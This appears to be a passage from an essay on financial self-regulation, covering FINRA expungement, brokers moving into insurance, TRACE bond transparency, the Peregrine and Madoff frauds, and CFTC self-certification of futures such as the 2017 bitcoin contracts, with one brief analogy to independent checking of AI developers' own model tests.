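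That comparison doesn't show whether deletion itself changes what a broker does next. To test this, Honigsberg and Jacob used the randomness in how FINRA picked its arbitrators. A computer drew a random list of candidates from those in the area, and each side struck out some names and ranked the rest. Some lists happened to contain more arbitrators who usually granted deletion requests. Two brokers with similar complaints could therefore have different chances of success by luck, and comparing their later records isolates the effect of winning. FINRA gave the researchers the lists, which are not public.

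Among brokers whose outcome depended on the draw, those who won later had about 0.31 more years with a new allegation than those who lost. Much of the increase came from allegations that they also got deleted. Some of it may therefore reflect brokers having learned to clear their files rather than treating customers worse, although each deletion began with a complaint. Winners were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm, which gave them more time to offend. Because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, a deletion also lowers the penalty for the next offense.

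An expunged record can work like a false pass, since a customer who looks up the broker sees nothing wrong. FINRA tightened the expungement process in October 2023. A broker who files a request separately from the customer's case now needs unanimous approval from three randomly chosen arbitrators, and state regulators can take part in the hearing. These changes address the problem of one-sided hearings, but the study's data end well before them, so the study cannot show whether they worked.

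### Leaving for a weaker regulator

A FINRA bar keeps someone out of brokerage firms, but not out of every job that involves selling investments. States license insurance sellers, many of whom offer annuities, which are contracts that pay an income and often depend on how the stock market performs. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson describe a Florida broker whom FINRA barred in 2008 over false account statements. The CFTC fined him $150,000 in 2010 and effectively barred him from commodities as well. In 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance license.

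To see how common this is, the three researchers matched BrokerCheck records with the SEC's register of investment advisers and with lists of insurance sellers from more than 30 states. About 457,000 people gave up their FINRA registration between 2012 and 2022 and stayed out. Roughly 27 percent of them were still registered with another financial regulator. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (2022), by the same researchers, had estimated a higher share, a "little over a third." Earlier research had often counted people who left FINRA as having left the financial industry.

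Former brokers who went into insurance had the worst histories. About 10 percent had a record of serious misconduct, compared with 2 percent of former brokers who were now advisers under the SEC. Serious misconduct here excludes ordinary customer disputes. Moving to insurance may not protect the public, because 92 percent of the former brokers in insurance could sell annuities, while fewer than 15 percent could sell property or casualty cover, such as home or car policies.

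FINRA then made it harder for firms to employ such brokers. In 2018 it proposed requiring firms to get its approval before hiring people with substantial misconduct records. In 2019 it proposed restrictions on firms that employed unusually many of them, some of which would have to set money aside for customers' claims. It adopted both rules largely unchanged in 2021. Honigsberg and colleagues compared the targeted brokers with similarly qualified brokers at the same firm, in the same county and year, who fell outside FINRA's definition. After the 2018 proposal, the targeted brokers became significantly more likely to leave, and thousands left.

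According to the study, 98 percent of those who left now hold insurance licenses, but the way the researchers identified insurance sellers made a very high percentage likely. The state lists covered only people with a current license in 2022, so someone who had dropped both registrations by then would not appear as an insurance seller. Almost all of those who left were brokers whom the researchers had identified as insurance sellers from those lists. The finding that many offenders stayed in insurance is more reliable than the exact figure.

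FINRA and the SEC declined to comment on the study when Financial Planning reported it in *FINRA rules pushed sketchy brokers toward insurance registration*. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the state regulators, replied that it keeps a national database of disciplinary actions and that FINRA sends the states monthly reports. But when the researchers asked states in the winter of 2024 for records of misconduct by insurance sellers, most refused, often saying that the information was confidential or that they didn't track it.

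### How government regulators compare

The weak regulators in this case are government agencies. Each year, some states act against one insurance seller in a hundred, and others against one in a thousand. Honigsberg and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Nearly half of state insurance commissioners go straight into the industry when they leave office. A 2022 article by the same researchers showed that more than one in ten of the state legislators who oversee insurance sell it or used to. An industry can evidently gain influence over a public agency without funding it or sitting on its board.

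Egan and colleagues found that 11 percent of people registered only with FINRA had a disclosure of some kind, compared with 12 percent of those registered only with the SEC and 22 percent of those registered with both. The similar rates for the first two groups don't establish that the two regulators are equally effective, because disclosures include bankruptcies and denied complaints as well as misconduct, and the groups do different work for different customers. People with both registrations may have a higher rate simply because they deal with the public more.

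A change in the law that didn't involve FINRA provides a cleaner test. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, moved investment advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from SEC to state oversight. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) compared these advisers with those who stayed under the SEC, before and after the move. Complaints against the advisers who moved rose 30 to 40 percent relative to the usual rate.

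Complaints rose most where the state regulator had fewer resources and where advisers were farther from its offices, which suggests that the increase wasn't due to state regulators being better at drawing out complaints. Advisers who already had complaints against them, or who had more conflicts of interest, also reacted more strongly to the weaker oversight. Congress used size to decide which advisers moved to state oversight, so the result doesn't depend on bad advisers seeking out an easy regulator.

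That comparison is between public agencies, so the study isolates the effect of weaker supervision rather than of self-regulation. It is relevant to FINRA because FINRA inspects its firms much more often than the SEC inspects investment advisers. SEC staff told Congress in 2011 that they had examined 9 percent of registered advisers in the previous fiscal year, half the share examined in 2004. FINRA examines more than half of its firms each year. The SEC's priorities for fiscal 2026 still single out advisers it has never examined, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers*. The SEC's examinations division has acknowledged that it has fewer resources, according to Warshaw Burstein's *SEC's 2026 examination summary*.

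The difference in examination rates supports the old argument that an industry-funded body can afford supervision that Congress won't pay for, although the rates don't measure how thorough the inspectors are or what they do when they find a problem. If Congress abolished FINRA and gave its work to an agency that inspected one firm in ten, customers could well be worse off.

Much of the evidence against FINRA would apply to other regulators too. Firms can rehire offenders under any regulator that lets most of them keep their licenses. Offenders can move to insurance because different bodies license different financial products, which would still be true if the SEC supervised brokers directly. None of these studies tests self-regulation itself, which would require comparing similar brokers under FINRA and under a government agency with the same budget.

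Expungement comes closest to a problem of FINRA's own making, since FINRA keeps the records, writes the rules for deleting them and runs the hearings. The industry has an advantage in those hearings even if no one at FINRA favors it. Honigsberg and Jacob cite later work by Egan and his co-authors on 9,000 FINRA arbitrations, in which industry-friendly arbitrators were more likely to be selected. The proposed explanation is that firms know more about the candidates than customers do. A government-run arbitration service that let both sides strike candidates would have the same weakness.

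### Publishing bond prices

FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had a clearer success when it made dealers disclose what they charged. Corporate bonds trade mostly through dealers, and for decades the public could not see the prices. A customer who got a quote by telephone could not compare it with what others had just paid. *Markets: Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (Bessembinder and Maxwell, 2008) describes how the NASD introduced the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE) in July 2002 and required dealers to report every trade in publicly issued corporate bonds. The NASD then published the prices, starting with some bonds and adding others in stages.

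Because TRACE was introduced in stages, economists could compare bonds whose prices had become public with similar bonds whose prices were still hidden. Most of the misconduct studies lack such a comparison group. *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2007) used a complete record of trades from January 2003 to January 2005 and found that the cost of trading a bond dropped when TRACE began to publish its prices. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) estimated that large investors' trading costs fell by about half.

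*The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* estimated the saving for the market as a whole at about $600 million a year. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* (Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin, 2022) associated the change with a fall of 0.14 percentage points in the extra interest companies had to pay on a typical new bond issue, or $700,000 a year on a $500 million bond.

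Researchers disagree about whether making bond prices public, which made trading cheaper, also reduced the amount of trading. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency* found that trading did not increase and by one measure fell, most sharply in riskier bonds. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) compared bonds of the same rating and size, traded by the same dealer at the same time, and found that volume rose once prices were public. This comparison is better controlled because it removes differences between dealers and between periods that could also affect trading. Another paper, which FINRA includes in its list of TRACE studies, found that dealers put less of their own money into the market in the years after the financial crisis. Bank-owned dealers accounted for the decline while other dealers expanded, which suggests that pressures on banks were a more likely cause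 than TRACE.

TRACE gave customers a price to compare with their own, without requiring FINRA to judge whether any particular dealer was honest. Dealers lost income because of it, so a body run purely for its members would have had little reason to adopt it. But the NASD was working under the SEC and had promised reforms only six years earlier.

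## Peregrine Financial: forged bank statements that passed industry audits

The NASD's bond-price system let customers see prices that didn't come from their own dealer. Until 2012, customers of futures brokers had no comparable way to check that their money was still in the bank. They relied on audits by the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory organization, which the CFTC oversees. The NFA regularly audited Peregrine Financial Group, a broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, yet its owner, Russell Wasendorf Sr., stole customers' money for almost twenty years before anyone noticed.

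### What Peregrine reported

People who trade futures deposit money with a broker as security against losses. US law requires the broker to keep that money separate from its own, so customers can get it back if the broker fails. Peregrine opened a separate customer account in 1992 at a local bank that later merged into U.S. Bank. Peregrine reported its customer funds to the NFA every day and to the CFTC every month.

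Peregrine's reports were false for years. The CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) against U.S. Bank alleges that Peregrine listed $90 million in its account there in August 2004, although the balance never exceeded $54 million. At least $36 million was therefore missing by then. On July 6, 2012, Peregrine reported about $380 million in customer funds, just over half of it at U.S. Bank. The U.S. Bank account actually held about $5 million, according to the NFA president's statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012).

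### How the forgeries passed

Wasendorf made sure that nobody else at Peregrine saw the real bank statements. *Confirmation.com's Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud* (Fox, 2012) reproduces his confession, in which he says that the bank mailed the statements to him and that within hours he made a counterfeit and gave it to the accounting department. The bookkeepers based the firm's ledgers and daily reports on the forged figures without needing to know about the fraud. An auditor who compared the ledgers with the forged statements would find that they matched.

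Auditors guard against forged statements by mailing the bank a form asking for the balance, which a bank officer fills in, signs and returns directly to them. Wasendorf defeated this check by renting P.O. Box 706 in Cedar Falls and printing it on a forged statement as the bank's address. Letters that the NFA and CFTC meant for the bank went to him, and he sent back forged replies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa's *Order* (2014). Roth testified that the address did not look odd because banks often use post office boxes for such requests. In January 2008 Wasendorf also told the bank not to confirm the account's balance to anyone.

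Peregrine's outside auditor, a sole practitioner, was deceived in the same way. The CFTC (2013) found that she let Peregrine's staff prepare the confirmation form, choose the recipient and hand her the envelope. She mailed it to Wasendorf's post office box. Both she and the auditor from the industry's regulator received replies from Wasendorf that appeared to come from the bank.

The CFTC had an early warning in 1999, when its auditors found an inaccurate record of customer funds and answers that seemed intended to mislead, and recommended sending the findings to the agency's enforcement division. The CFTC did not audit Peregrine again until 2007, and that audit was limited. After the collapse, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler said the agency relied on industry-funded regulators for routine oversight partly because its $205 million budget was inadequate, according to InvestmentNews' *Peregrine's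 fraud went undetected in two U.S. agency reviews*.

### The true balance reached the NFA in 2011

The fraud nearly came to light fourteen months earlier than it did. On May 13, 2011, Peregrine's compliance officer, who didn't know about the fraud, asked a U.S. Bank employee to confirm the balance. Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million, but the employee emailed the NFA the correct figure, $7,181,336.36.

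Wasendorf found out and told the employee there had been a mistake. On the next business day he sent the NFA a "corrected" form showing $218,650,550.96, with her forged signature. The court found that the NFA accepted it without question and investigated no further. According to RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), an investment firm's account of the later outside review, the staff auditor assumed a supervisor would deal with the discrepancy, and the supervisor never compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's documents.

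The NFA briefly had the independent evidence it needed, but let the audited firm replace it. A phone call to the employee might have exposed the forgery.

### Online confirmation

In June 2012 the NFA began another audit and told Peregrine that it would now confirm balances through Confirmation.com, a web service that sends the auditor's request to a bank employee it has already verified is authorized to answer. The reply comes back through the same service. The firm has to authorize the bank to answer, but it does not supply the bank's address or handle the reply. This meant Wasendorf could no longer forge the bank's answer, although he could still delay the process.

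Fox, who founded the service and so had a commercial interest in the story, says that Wasendorf resisted for months. Roth mentioned a delay of only about a week in his testimony. Wasendorf gave his authorization on Sunday, July 8, and attempted suicide the next day, leaving a signed confession. The NFA then had Peregrine's staff go to the bank and put the manager on the phone. The manager gave the true balance and said that the confirmations the NFA had received in 2010 and 2011 were inflated too.

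The NFA's chairman credited its auditors with uncovering the fraud. RCM Alternatives gave them less credit, noting that an NFA director had said the move to electronic confirmation came about because Bank of America stopped accepting paper requests some time after 2008. If so, the NFA knew of a better method well before using it at Peregrine.

### Losses and recoveries

Wasendorf pleaded guilty to embezzling $215.5 million from more than 13,000 customers, although the CFTC (2015) put the number of defrauded clients at more than 24,000. In January 2013 a judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison and ordered him to repay the full amount, but he had already spent much of it. According to the CFTC's complaint, between 2008 and 2012 he spent customers' money on his publishing and construction companies, restaurant, private plane and former wife.

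Late in 2012, customers still could not access more than 60 percent of the money frozen in the bankruptcy, according to Fox. *U.S. Bank National Association Must Pay $18M to Peregrine Customers, Says Court* reported that a court ordered the bank to return $18 million to customers after the CFTC accused it of treating the customer account as an ordinary checking account. That was about 8 percent of what Wasendorf had taken. Forex Fraud's *Peregrine Financial Group* describes significant recoveries by September 2015.

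### Competent audits that missed the theft

The NFA's public directors hired Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, to find out what had gone wrong. Its investigators reviewed the audits from 1995 to 2012 and interviewed 32 people, including Wasendorf. The National Futures Association (2013) announced that the investigators had concluded that it conducted its audits "in a competent fashion" and followed the industry's standard steps.

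The announcement left out most of the criticism. One person told the investigators that the audits were "essentially a paper exercise." Of the 23 NFA employees who had audited Peregrine, 18 had come straight from college. *NFA Ignores Independent Audit Criticism and Pats Themselves On The Back* (Finberg, 2013) quotes findings that some auditors did not know that only Wasendorf had access to the original bank statements, or that the outside auditor worked alone. Peregrine lost more than $12 million between 2000 and 2011, while Wasendorf put in more than $69 million that he presented as his own. The auditors did not properly examine where that money came from.

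These two sets of findings are compatible. An inexperienced auditor can complete every step on a checklist correctly, and this checklist did not require auditors to check whether the bank's address was genuine. More skepticism would have helped, especially in May 2011, but a method that works only when a junior auditor distrusts a convincing document will fail often.

The investigators also said that, unlike in the Madoff case, no customer or whistleblower had complained about the fraud. But Fox's slides list a 2004 letter from a client about misuse of customers' money and a 2009 anonymous tip asking the NFA to check Peregrine's bank information. If Fox is right, the NFA had reason to go beyond its usual steps.

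The NFA's board accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations, which included checking firms' internal controls, outside auditors' qualifications and the sources of new capital. The NFA kept its senior managers, though four gave up a year's bonus.

The larger change came soon after the collapse, when the NFA and CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, agreed to confirm every customer account electronically. By January 2013 they had a system that collected balances each day from all the banks holding customers' money, compared them with the brokers' reports and flagged any material difference. In May 2011, this system would have compared Peregrine's reported $218.7 million with the bank's $7.2 million and raised an alert that day. It also made the check depend much less on who did the audit.

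### How FINRA and the SEC missed Madoff

Regulators had already received a warning about relying on a firm's own documents. Bernard Madoff ran a legitimate stock-dealing business in New York. He claimed to invest clients' money through the same firm, but he made no trades for them and paid earlier investors with later investors' deposits. He confessed in December 2008, after causing an estimated $64 billion in losses.

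FINRA and the NASD had examined Bernard Madoff's dealing business at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009), by a committee of FINRA's public governors, reconstructs those examinations. In the last one, in 2007, a capable examiner spent 78.5 hours and found an error of $7,201.68 in the firm's capital of more than $543 million. The firm told him it had no customers. When he asked for bank statements, it gave him those for the dealing business's accounts at the Bank of New York and left out the account at JPMorgan Chase that held investors' money. It showed him its offices on the 18th and 19th floors but not the one on the 17th, where it ran the fraud.

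FINRA's examiners could have found some contradictory evidence. Madoff had registered with the SEC as an investment adviser in 2006, reporting 23 clients and $17 billion under management. FINRA ran the database that held this filing, but its examiner had no direct access to it and did not look at the public version. When FINRA examined Cohmad, a related broker that recruited investors for Madoff, its examiners accepted an explanation that his firm was paying Cohmad for help with trades. Such fees should vary with the number of trades, but the monthly payment was exactly $581,150.17 in eight months of 2005.

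Nearly three years before Peregrine collapsed, Bowsher and colleagues urged FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms" and to check some of that data with banks and other outsiders. They also argued that FINRA might well have caught Madoff if Congress had given it authority over investment advisers. That is doubtful, because the SEC had that authority and also failed to catch him.

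The SEC also had detailed complaints about Madoff going back to 1992, whereas Bowsher and colleagues found no sign that FINRA had received any. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009), the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, found that the agency had conducted three examinations and two investigations, none of them thorough and competent. He found no evidence that financial or other improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff. Capture is therefore a poor explanation for the SEC's failure, and so is industry funding, since the SEC is a government agency.

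SEC investigators asked Madoff for his account number at the Depository Trust Company, the central body that holds most US shares and records who owns them. "I thought it was the end, game over," Madoff told the inspector general's office, according to the ABA Journal. But the investigators never called the company, and Kotz described this as perhaps their most egregious omission. A call would have revealed that Madoff was not trading on anything like the scale he claimed. In a follow-up review published by the SEC (2009), outside consultants repeated parts of the examinations and showed that independent trading data would have exposed the fraud.

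The failed examinations also did harm by leading some investors to treat an inconclusive examination as a pass. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled* reports that these investors took comfort from knowing the SEC had looked at Madoff's business.

### Evidence the firm cannot alter

Wasendorf forged documents, while Madoff also chose which genuine ones FINRA saw. Asking the bank directly exposes a forged statement because it checks whether the money on the firm's books exists. It does not reveal an account that the firm never mentions, and FINRA's check of Madoff's capital was not designed to find one. To find an omission, an examiner has to ask someone who would know about the missing business, as the Depository Trust Company would have known about Madoff's trades.

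The NFA's daily comparison has a similar limit. It shows how much customer money is in the bank but not how much the broker owes its customers. A broker that understated what it owed could steal the difference and still report a correct bank balance. Someone would have to ask the customers what they were owed to catch this.

Outside evidence also helps only if the regulator acts on it. Bowsher and colleagues found that between 2003 and 2005 the NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's brokerage. One was a five-page letter from the SEC explaining why the promised returns were implausible. The NASD's Dallas office cut its inquiry short because it doubted the certificates were securities within its authority, and FINRA did not begin a fraud investigation until 2008. Investors' holdings grew from about $1.5 billion in late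 2004 to $7.2 billion when the SEC shut the program down in 2009.

In the Peregrine and Madoff cases, an outside institution routinely kept a record that would have exposed the fraud, so checking it would have taken little effort. When an AI developer tests its own model, there may be no such record, and someone outside the company would then have to rerun the tests to check the results.

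## Futures contracts that exchanges certify themselves, 2000 to 2020

The CFTC has let futures exchanges certify their own new contracts since 2000, and they have launched thousands of products this way.

### How a futures contract works and how traders can rig one

A futures contract commits two parties to trade a fixed amount of something on a later date at a price they agree today. Beylin (2025), in *Event Contracts Are a Step Too Far for Derivatives Regulation*, uses a farmer and a bakery to explain why people use these contracts. Suppose the farmer sells 5,000 bushels of wheat for autumn delivery at $6 a bushel. If the price has fallen to $5 by harvest, she gets $25,000 for her crop and gains $5,000 on the contract. If it has risen to $7, she gets $35,000 for her crop and loses $5,000 on the contract. Either way she ends up with $30,000. The bakery can fix its costs in the same way by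 buying futures. People who never trade futures also benefit, because they can look up the futures price when they negotiate their own deals.

Many futures contracts end in a cash payment instead of a delivery. On the last day, the exchange takes a reference price from the ordinary (spot) market, and the loser pays the winner the difference between that price and the contract price. A trader can profit by moving the reference price if his futures position is much larger than the trades needed to move it. Suppose he holds futures on 1,000 units, buys 20 units just as the exchange takes the price, and pushes it up by $3. He gains $3,000 on the futures. If the price then drops back, he loses at most about $60 on the 20 units. Traders call this "banging the close," and Reiners notes in *Bitcoin Futures* that it has a long history.

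With contracts that end in delivery, the risk is instead that a trader will buy more wheat than the sellers can find, then charge them almost anything to let them out of the deal. Exchanges can reduce both risks by how they design the contract, for instance by accepting wheat at more locations or by averaging the reference price over many trades. US law therefore forbids an exchange to list a contract that is "readily susceptible to manipulation."

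### Approval before 2000

From 1974 to 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract and had to show that the contract would not be contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) describes how the agency turned this requirement into two tests, one for economic purpose and a broader one for the public interest. Under a 1975 guideline, the exchange had to show that businesses could be expected to use the contract for hedging or pricing on a more than occasional basis.

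Gorham and Kundu report in *A Half-Century of Product Innovation and Competition at U.S. Futures Exchanges* that an exchange had to justify every term of a contract in a thick document that took months, and sometimes more than a year, to write. The CFTC then had up to 12 months to decide whether to approve it. Exchanges complained to Congress that their European competitors could get approval in weeks.

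The CFTC says it never prohibited a contract for lacking an economic purpose. In the 1980s and 1990s it approved futures on catastrophe insurance, barge freight rates and the temperature in Atlanta. An advisory committee had argued in 1976 that the agency should refuse a contract only if it found that trading it would be against the public interest. The committee reasoned that an actively traded contract would normally be useful and that nobody would trade an unwanted one.

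A test can do some good even if it never leads to a refusal. An exchange facing a year of work had reason to drop a proposal it could not defend, and dropped proposals would not appear in the count of refusals. The CFTC also had a reason to play down the old test in 2026, because it was arguing against reviving that test for event contracts.

### What an exchange files under Regulation 40.2

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 made approval optional by letting exchanges certify contracts themselves. At first, Gorham and Kundu write, an exchange had to send the CFTC only a copy of the contract and a letter certifying that it complied with the law. It was then up to the CFTC to find out whether the contract did comply.

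Exchanges must now file more under CFTC Regulation 40.2, whose current text appears in the eCFR as *§ 40.2 Listing products for trading by certification*. The exchange files the contract's terms, the intended start date for trading, and a certification that the product complies with the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's regulations. It must also explain why the product complies and supply or cite the evidence it relied on. It posts the filing on its website but can black out parts it wants to keep confidential. CFTC staff can ask for more evidence at any time, including after trading has begun.

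The CFTC must receive the complete filing by the open of business on the business day before trading starts. For example, a filing that arrives before the agency opens on Monday allows trading on Tuesday. The CFTC's *Self-Certification Filing Procedures* sets the deadline at the close of business, but the regulation is the binding text.

The CFTC has few ways to stop a listing. It can suspend one while it pursues the exchange for filing a false certification, or while it considers a petition to change the contract's terms. The commissioners can't delegate this decision to staff. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) has the same wording, so these limits already applied when bitcoin futures arrived. Regulation 40.2 does not list "novel or complex" issues as a ground for staying a new contract, though Reiners writes that the CFTC can stay one for that reason. That ground belongs to a separate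 procedure for changes to an exchange's rules, which gives the agency ten business days to review them.

Once a contract is trading, the CFTC can still sue the exchange for listing one that traders could easily manipulate. Since 2010 it has also been able to prohibit certain event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest.

Exchanges took a year or two to get used to certifying their own products. Reiners counts 23 approved and 24 certified products in 2000. From 2002, certified products far outnumbered approved ones, and by 2017 exchanges were introducing new contracts only through certification.

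### More contracts, most of them short-lived

Gorham and Kundu built a database of the 916 futures contracts that US exchanges launched between 1956 and 2010. Launches averaged about five a year in the 1950s and 1960s and about 15 a year in the 1970s. They rose sharply in the 1990s and peaked at 65 in 2007.

The 2000 act was one cause of the later growth, but trading was also moving from the exchange floor to computers. A new electronic contract needed only room on a server instead of floor space and people to trade it. The big Chicago exchanges switched in 2003 and 2004, soon after the act, and Gorham and Kundu did not try to separate the two effects. The rise had also begun before either change.

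Most new contracts failed. Their median lifespan was three years, and slightly more than half had no trading in their fifth year. Among original designs, as opposed to copies and variations, the median contract traded about 15,700 times over its life, while the mean was 31 million because a few very successful contracts accounted for most of the volume. *Competition and innovation in U.S. futures markets* (2008) similarly found that about 59 percent of the futures contracts that exchanges had launched no longer traded.

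This failure rate predates self-certification. An earlier study, cited by Gorham and Kundu, found that only about a quarter of 130 contracts launched between 1960 and 1977 were trading at least 10,000 times a year by their third year. The CFTC's reviewers were evidently no better than the exchanges at predicting what people would want to trade. When a contract attracts too little trading, the exchange loses what it spent developing and marketing it, and few other people are hurt. A false pass would be a contract that attracts traders and that someone then manipulates, and lifespans are very weak evidence of how often that happened.

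### Manipulation when exchanges policed themselves

No study appears to have compared how often traders manipulated contracts that exchanges certified themselves and contracts that the CFTC approved. Prosecution counts are a poor measure of manipulation. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) quotes CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton as saying that the agency had won only one manipulation prosecution in 35 years. Chilton wanted Congress to change the law because cases were so hard to win. The low number therefore reflects the difficulty of proof at least as much as the honesty of traders.

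The evidence is better on what exchanges did when no law against manipulation existed. *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges* (Pirrong 1995) disputes some economists' argument that such laws were unnecessary because an exchange with a reputation for rigged prices would lose business. An exchange's members care about the customers they might lose, but they are likely to ignore the harm to customers who would keep trading anyway and to people outside the exchange who rely on its prices. Customers may have no other exchange to go to, and members may fail to agree on action even when it would benefit them as a group.

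Pirrong then examined the history of ten exchanges before laws against manipulation existed. The exchanges took few, if any, measures to curb manipulation. His preferred remedy was to make manipulators pay in proportion to the harm they caused.

*Exchanges*, a later analysis, adds that exchanges have struggled to adopt useful rules when those rules would shift a lot of money from some members to others. Rules against manipulation are a clear example, because members who profit from manipulation have a strong incentive to vote against them. Nasdaq dealers had similar influence over the NASD.

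Pirrong's history covers exchanges that had no outside regulator, while the exchanges that certified contracts after 2000 worked under a federal ban on manipulation and an agency that could sue them. His evidence suggests that the law was a large part of why the later exchanges had a good record, to the extent that they did.

### Bitcoin futures in December 2017

On December 1, 2017, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and a smaller competitor, the CBOE Futures Exchange (CFE), certified futures contracts on the price of bitcoin. A third exchange, the Cantor Exchange, also certified bitcoin options that paid a fixed sum or nothing. CFE opened trading on December 10, and within two and a half hours a 10 percent jump in the price triggered an automatic halt. CME opened trading on December 17, the day bitcoin reached a record of $20,089. A month later the price had fallen 43 percent, to $11,431.

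The firms that guarantee futures trades were unhappy. A clearing house stands between every buyer and seller and pays the winner if the loser cannot. Its members, mostly large banks and brokers, guarantee their customers' trades and pay into a shared fund. If a bitcoin trader defaulted and his broker then failed, the fund might have to cover the loss with money from firms that had refused to handle bitcoin trades.

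Four days before the certifications, Peterffy (2017), the chairman of Interactive Brokers, asked clearing members to oppose clearing bitcoin alongside other futures until the CFTC had studied the risk. Lukken (2017), writing on behalf of 64 clearing firms in *Open letter to CFTC chairman Giancarlo regarding the listing of cryptocurrency derivatives*, objected that a one-day process suited standard products but made no allowance for a risky, unfamiliar one. The exchanges decided what to list, but the clearing firms would bear most of the losses. He wanted a public discussion of whether bitcoin should have its own guarantee fund, or whether the exchanges should put up more of their own money to absorb losses first. He added that, as he understood it, some exchanges had not consulted their own risk committees.

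The CFTC (2018) answered that it had no grounds for a stay and that the law did not let it require a separate fund or call for public comment. Its staff had, however, spent months discussing the contracts with the exchanges. CFE first approached them in July 2017, and the exchanges revised the terms through several drafts before certifying. The agency called this a "heightened review." The main conditions were:

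- Traders had to put down an unusually large deposit, or margin: 47 percent of the contract's value at CME and 44 percent at CFE, more than ten times the rate for CME's corn futures.
- The exchanges had to report large traders to the CFTC, starting at positions of five bitcoins or less.
- They had to obtain trading data from the platforms where people bought and sold bitcoin itself, watch for odd price movements, and share settlement data with the CFTC on request.
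- They had to coordinate their launches so that CFTC staff could follow trading minute by minute.

The margins dealt with much of the clearing firms' immediate worry. Futures traders settle their losses every day, so the margin has to cover only the fall between one settlement and the next, and even bitcoin rarely drops 44 percent in a day. The old approval system might have done less about margins, since Reiners notes that it generally left their levels out of the CFTC's review.

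Reiners doubts the rest of the review. He found no mention of a "heightened review" before January 2018 and suspects that the CFTC invented the label afterwards. He also argues that the contracts failed the manipulation standard. CFE settled its contract at the price in a daily auction on Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange, which often failed to sell a single bitcoin. Banging the close costs less when the market that sets the price is thinly traded. CME drew its price from four platforms, which made it harder to manipulate, but Reiners saw signs of manipulation across the bitcoin market. The SEC had refused to approve a bitcoin fund for that reason.

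The CFTC replied, in effect, that stopping the futures would not have stopped people from buying bitcoin, and that the data-sharing agreements gave it information about a market no federal agency supervised. Reiners points out that this information was limited because the platforms that shared data handled only a small part of bitcoin trading.

Later events supported his concern about Gemini, at least for a while. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) alleged that Gemini gave the agency's staff false or misleading information from July to December 2017, while they were evaluating the contract. According to Duke University's *CFTC Complaint Against Gemini Reveals Weaknesses in the Agency's Approach to Virtual Currency* (2022), the alleged deception concerned how much trading took place on Gemini, which directly affects how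 easily someone could move the price. In January 2025 a court ordered Gemini to pay $5 million, according to the CFTC's *Gemini Trust Ordered to pay $5 Million* (2025). Reuters' *Gemini agrees to $5 million fine, injunction over CFTC charges, filing shows* (2025) reports that the company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In May 2026 the CFTC reversed its position and joined Gemini in asking the court to cancel parts of the order, arguing that the case rested on unreliable evidence, according to Value the Markets' *CFTC Seeks Reversal of $5 Million Penalty Against Gemini Trust Company*. Whatever the court decides, the agency took more than four years to bring the case. Its staff had also relied on a company with a stake in the result for facts about that company's own market, a weakness also present in the Peregrine case.

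The dispute changed practice more than law. The Center for Financial Stability's *CFTC Leaders Respond to Criticisms Raised in Vatican Document* summarizes what CFTC staff came to expect for future virtual currency contracts. Clearing houses were to submit their proposed margins and explain how they had considered affected firms' views, and exchanges were to pass on market feedback. In remarks the CFTC published in February 2018, Commissioner Rostin Behnam supported self-certification "unequivocally" but said the agency should have used its existing power to accept the bitcoin contracts for voluntary review by the full Commission. Reiners went further and called for a return to compulsory approval. That would have given clearing firms time to object, but the bitcoin contracts might well have passed anyway, because the economic purpose test had never blocked a contract.

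### Why the regime mostly held

Reiners writes that self-certification received little scrutiny from academics or the press before bitcoin. He suspects that the large number of new contracts contributed to the 2008 financial crisis but concedes that nobody knows how much. The better-documented problem was in derivatives traded outside exchanges, which no exchange had certified. Their face value grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in mid-2008.

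One reason for the quiet was that most new contracts had familiar designs. In Gorham and Kundu's data, 56 percent of new contracts copied another exchange's contract or varied one that the same exchange already listed. Many of the rest differed only slightly from existing contracts, such as miniature versions of them. An exchange that certified a new grade of wheat could draw on decades of experience with the old ones, and so could a CFTC reviewer who read the filing afterwards.

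The CFTC also knew the exchanges well. Four of them launched 758 of the 916 contracts, or 83 percent. An exchange that files often has a reason to keep the agency's trust, which may be why CME and CFE accepted conditions on their bitcoin futures that the CFTC had little legal power to impose. The threat of enforcement worked here much as Douglas's shotgun did, although the CFTC could not have carried it out quickly.

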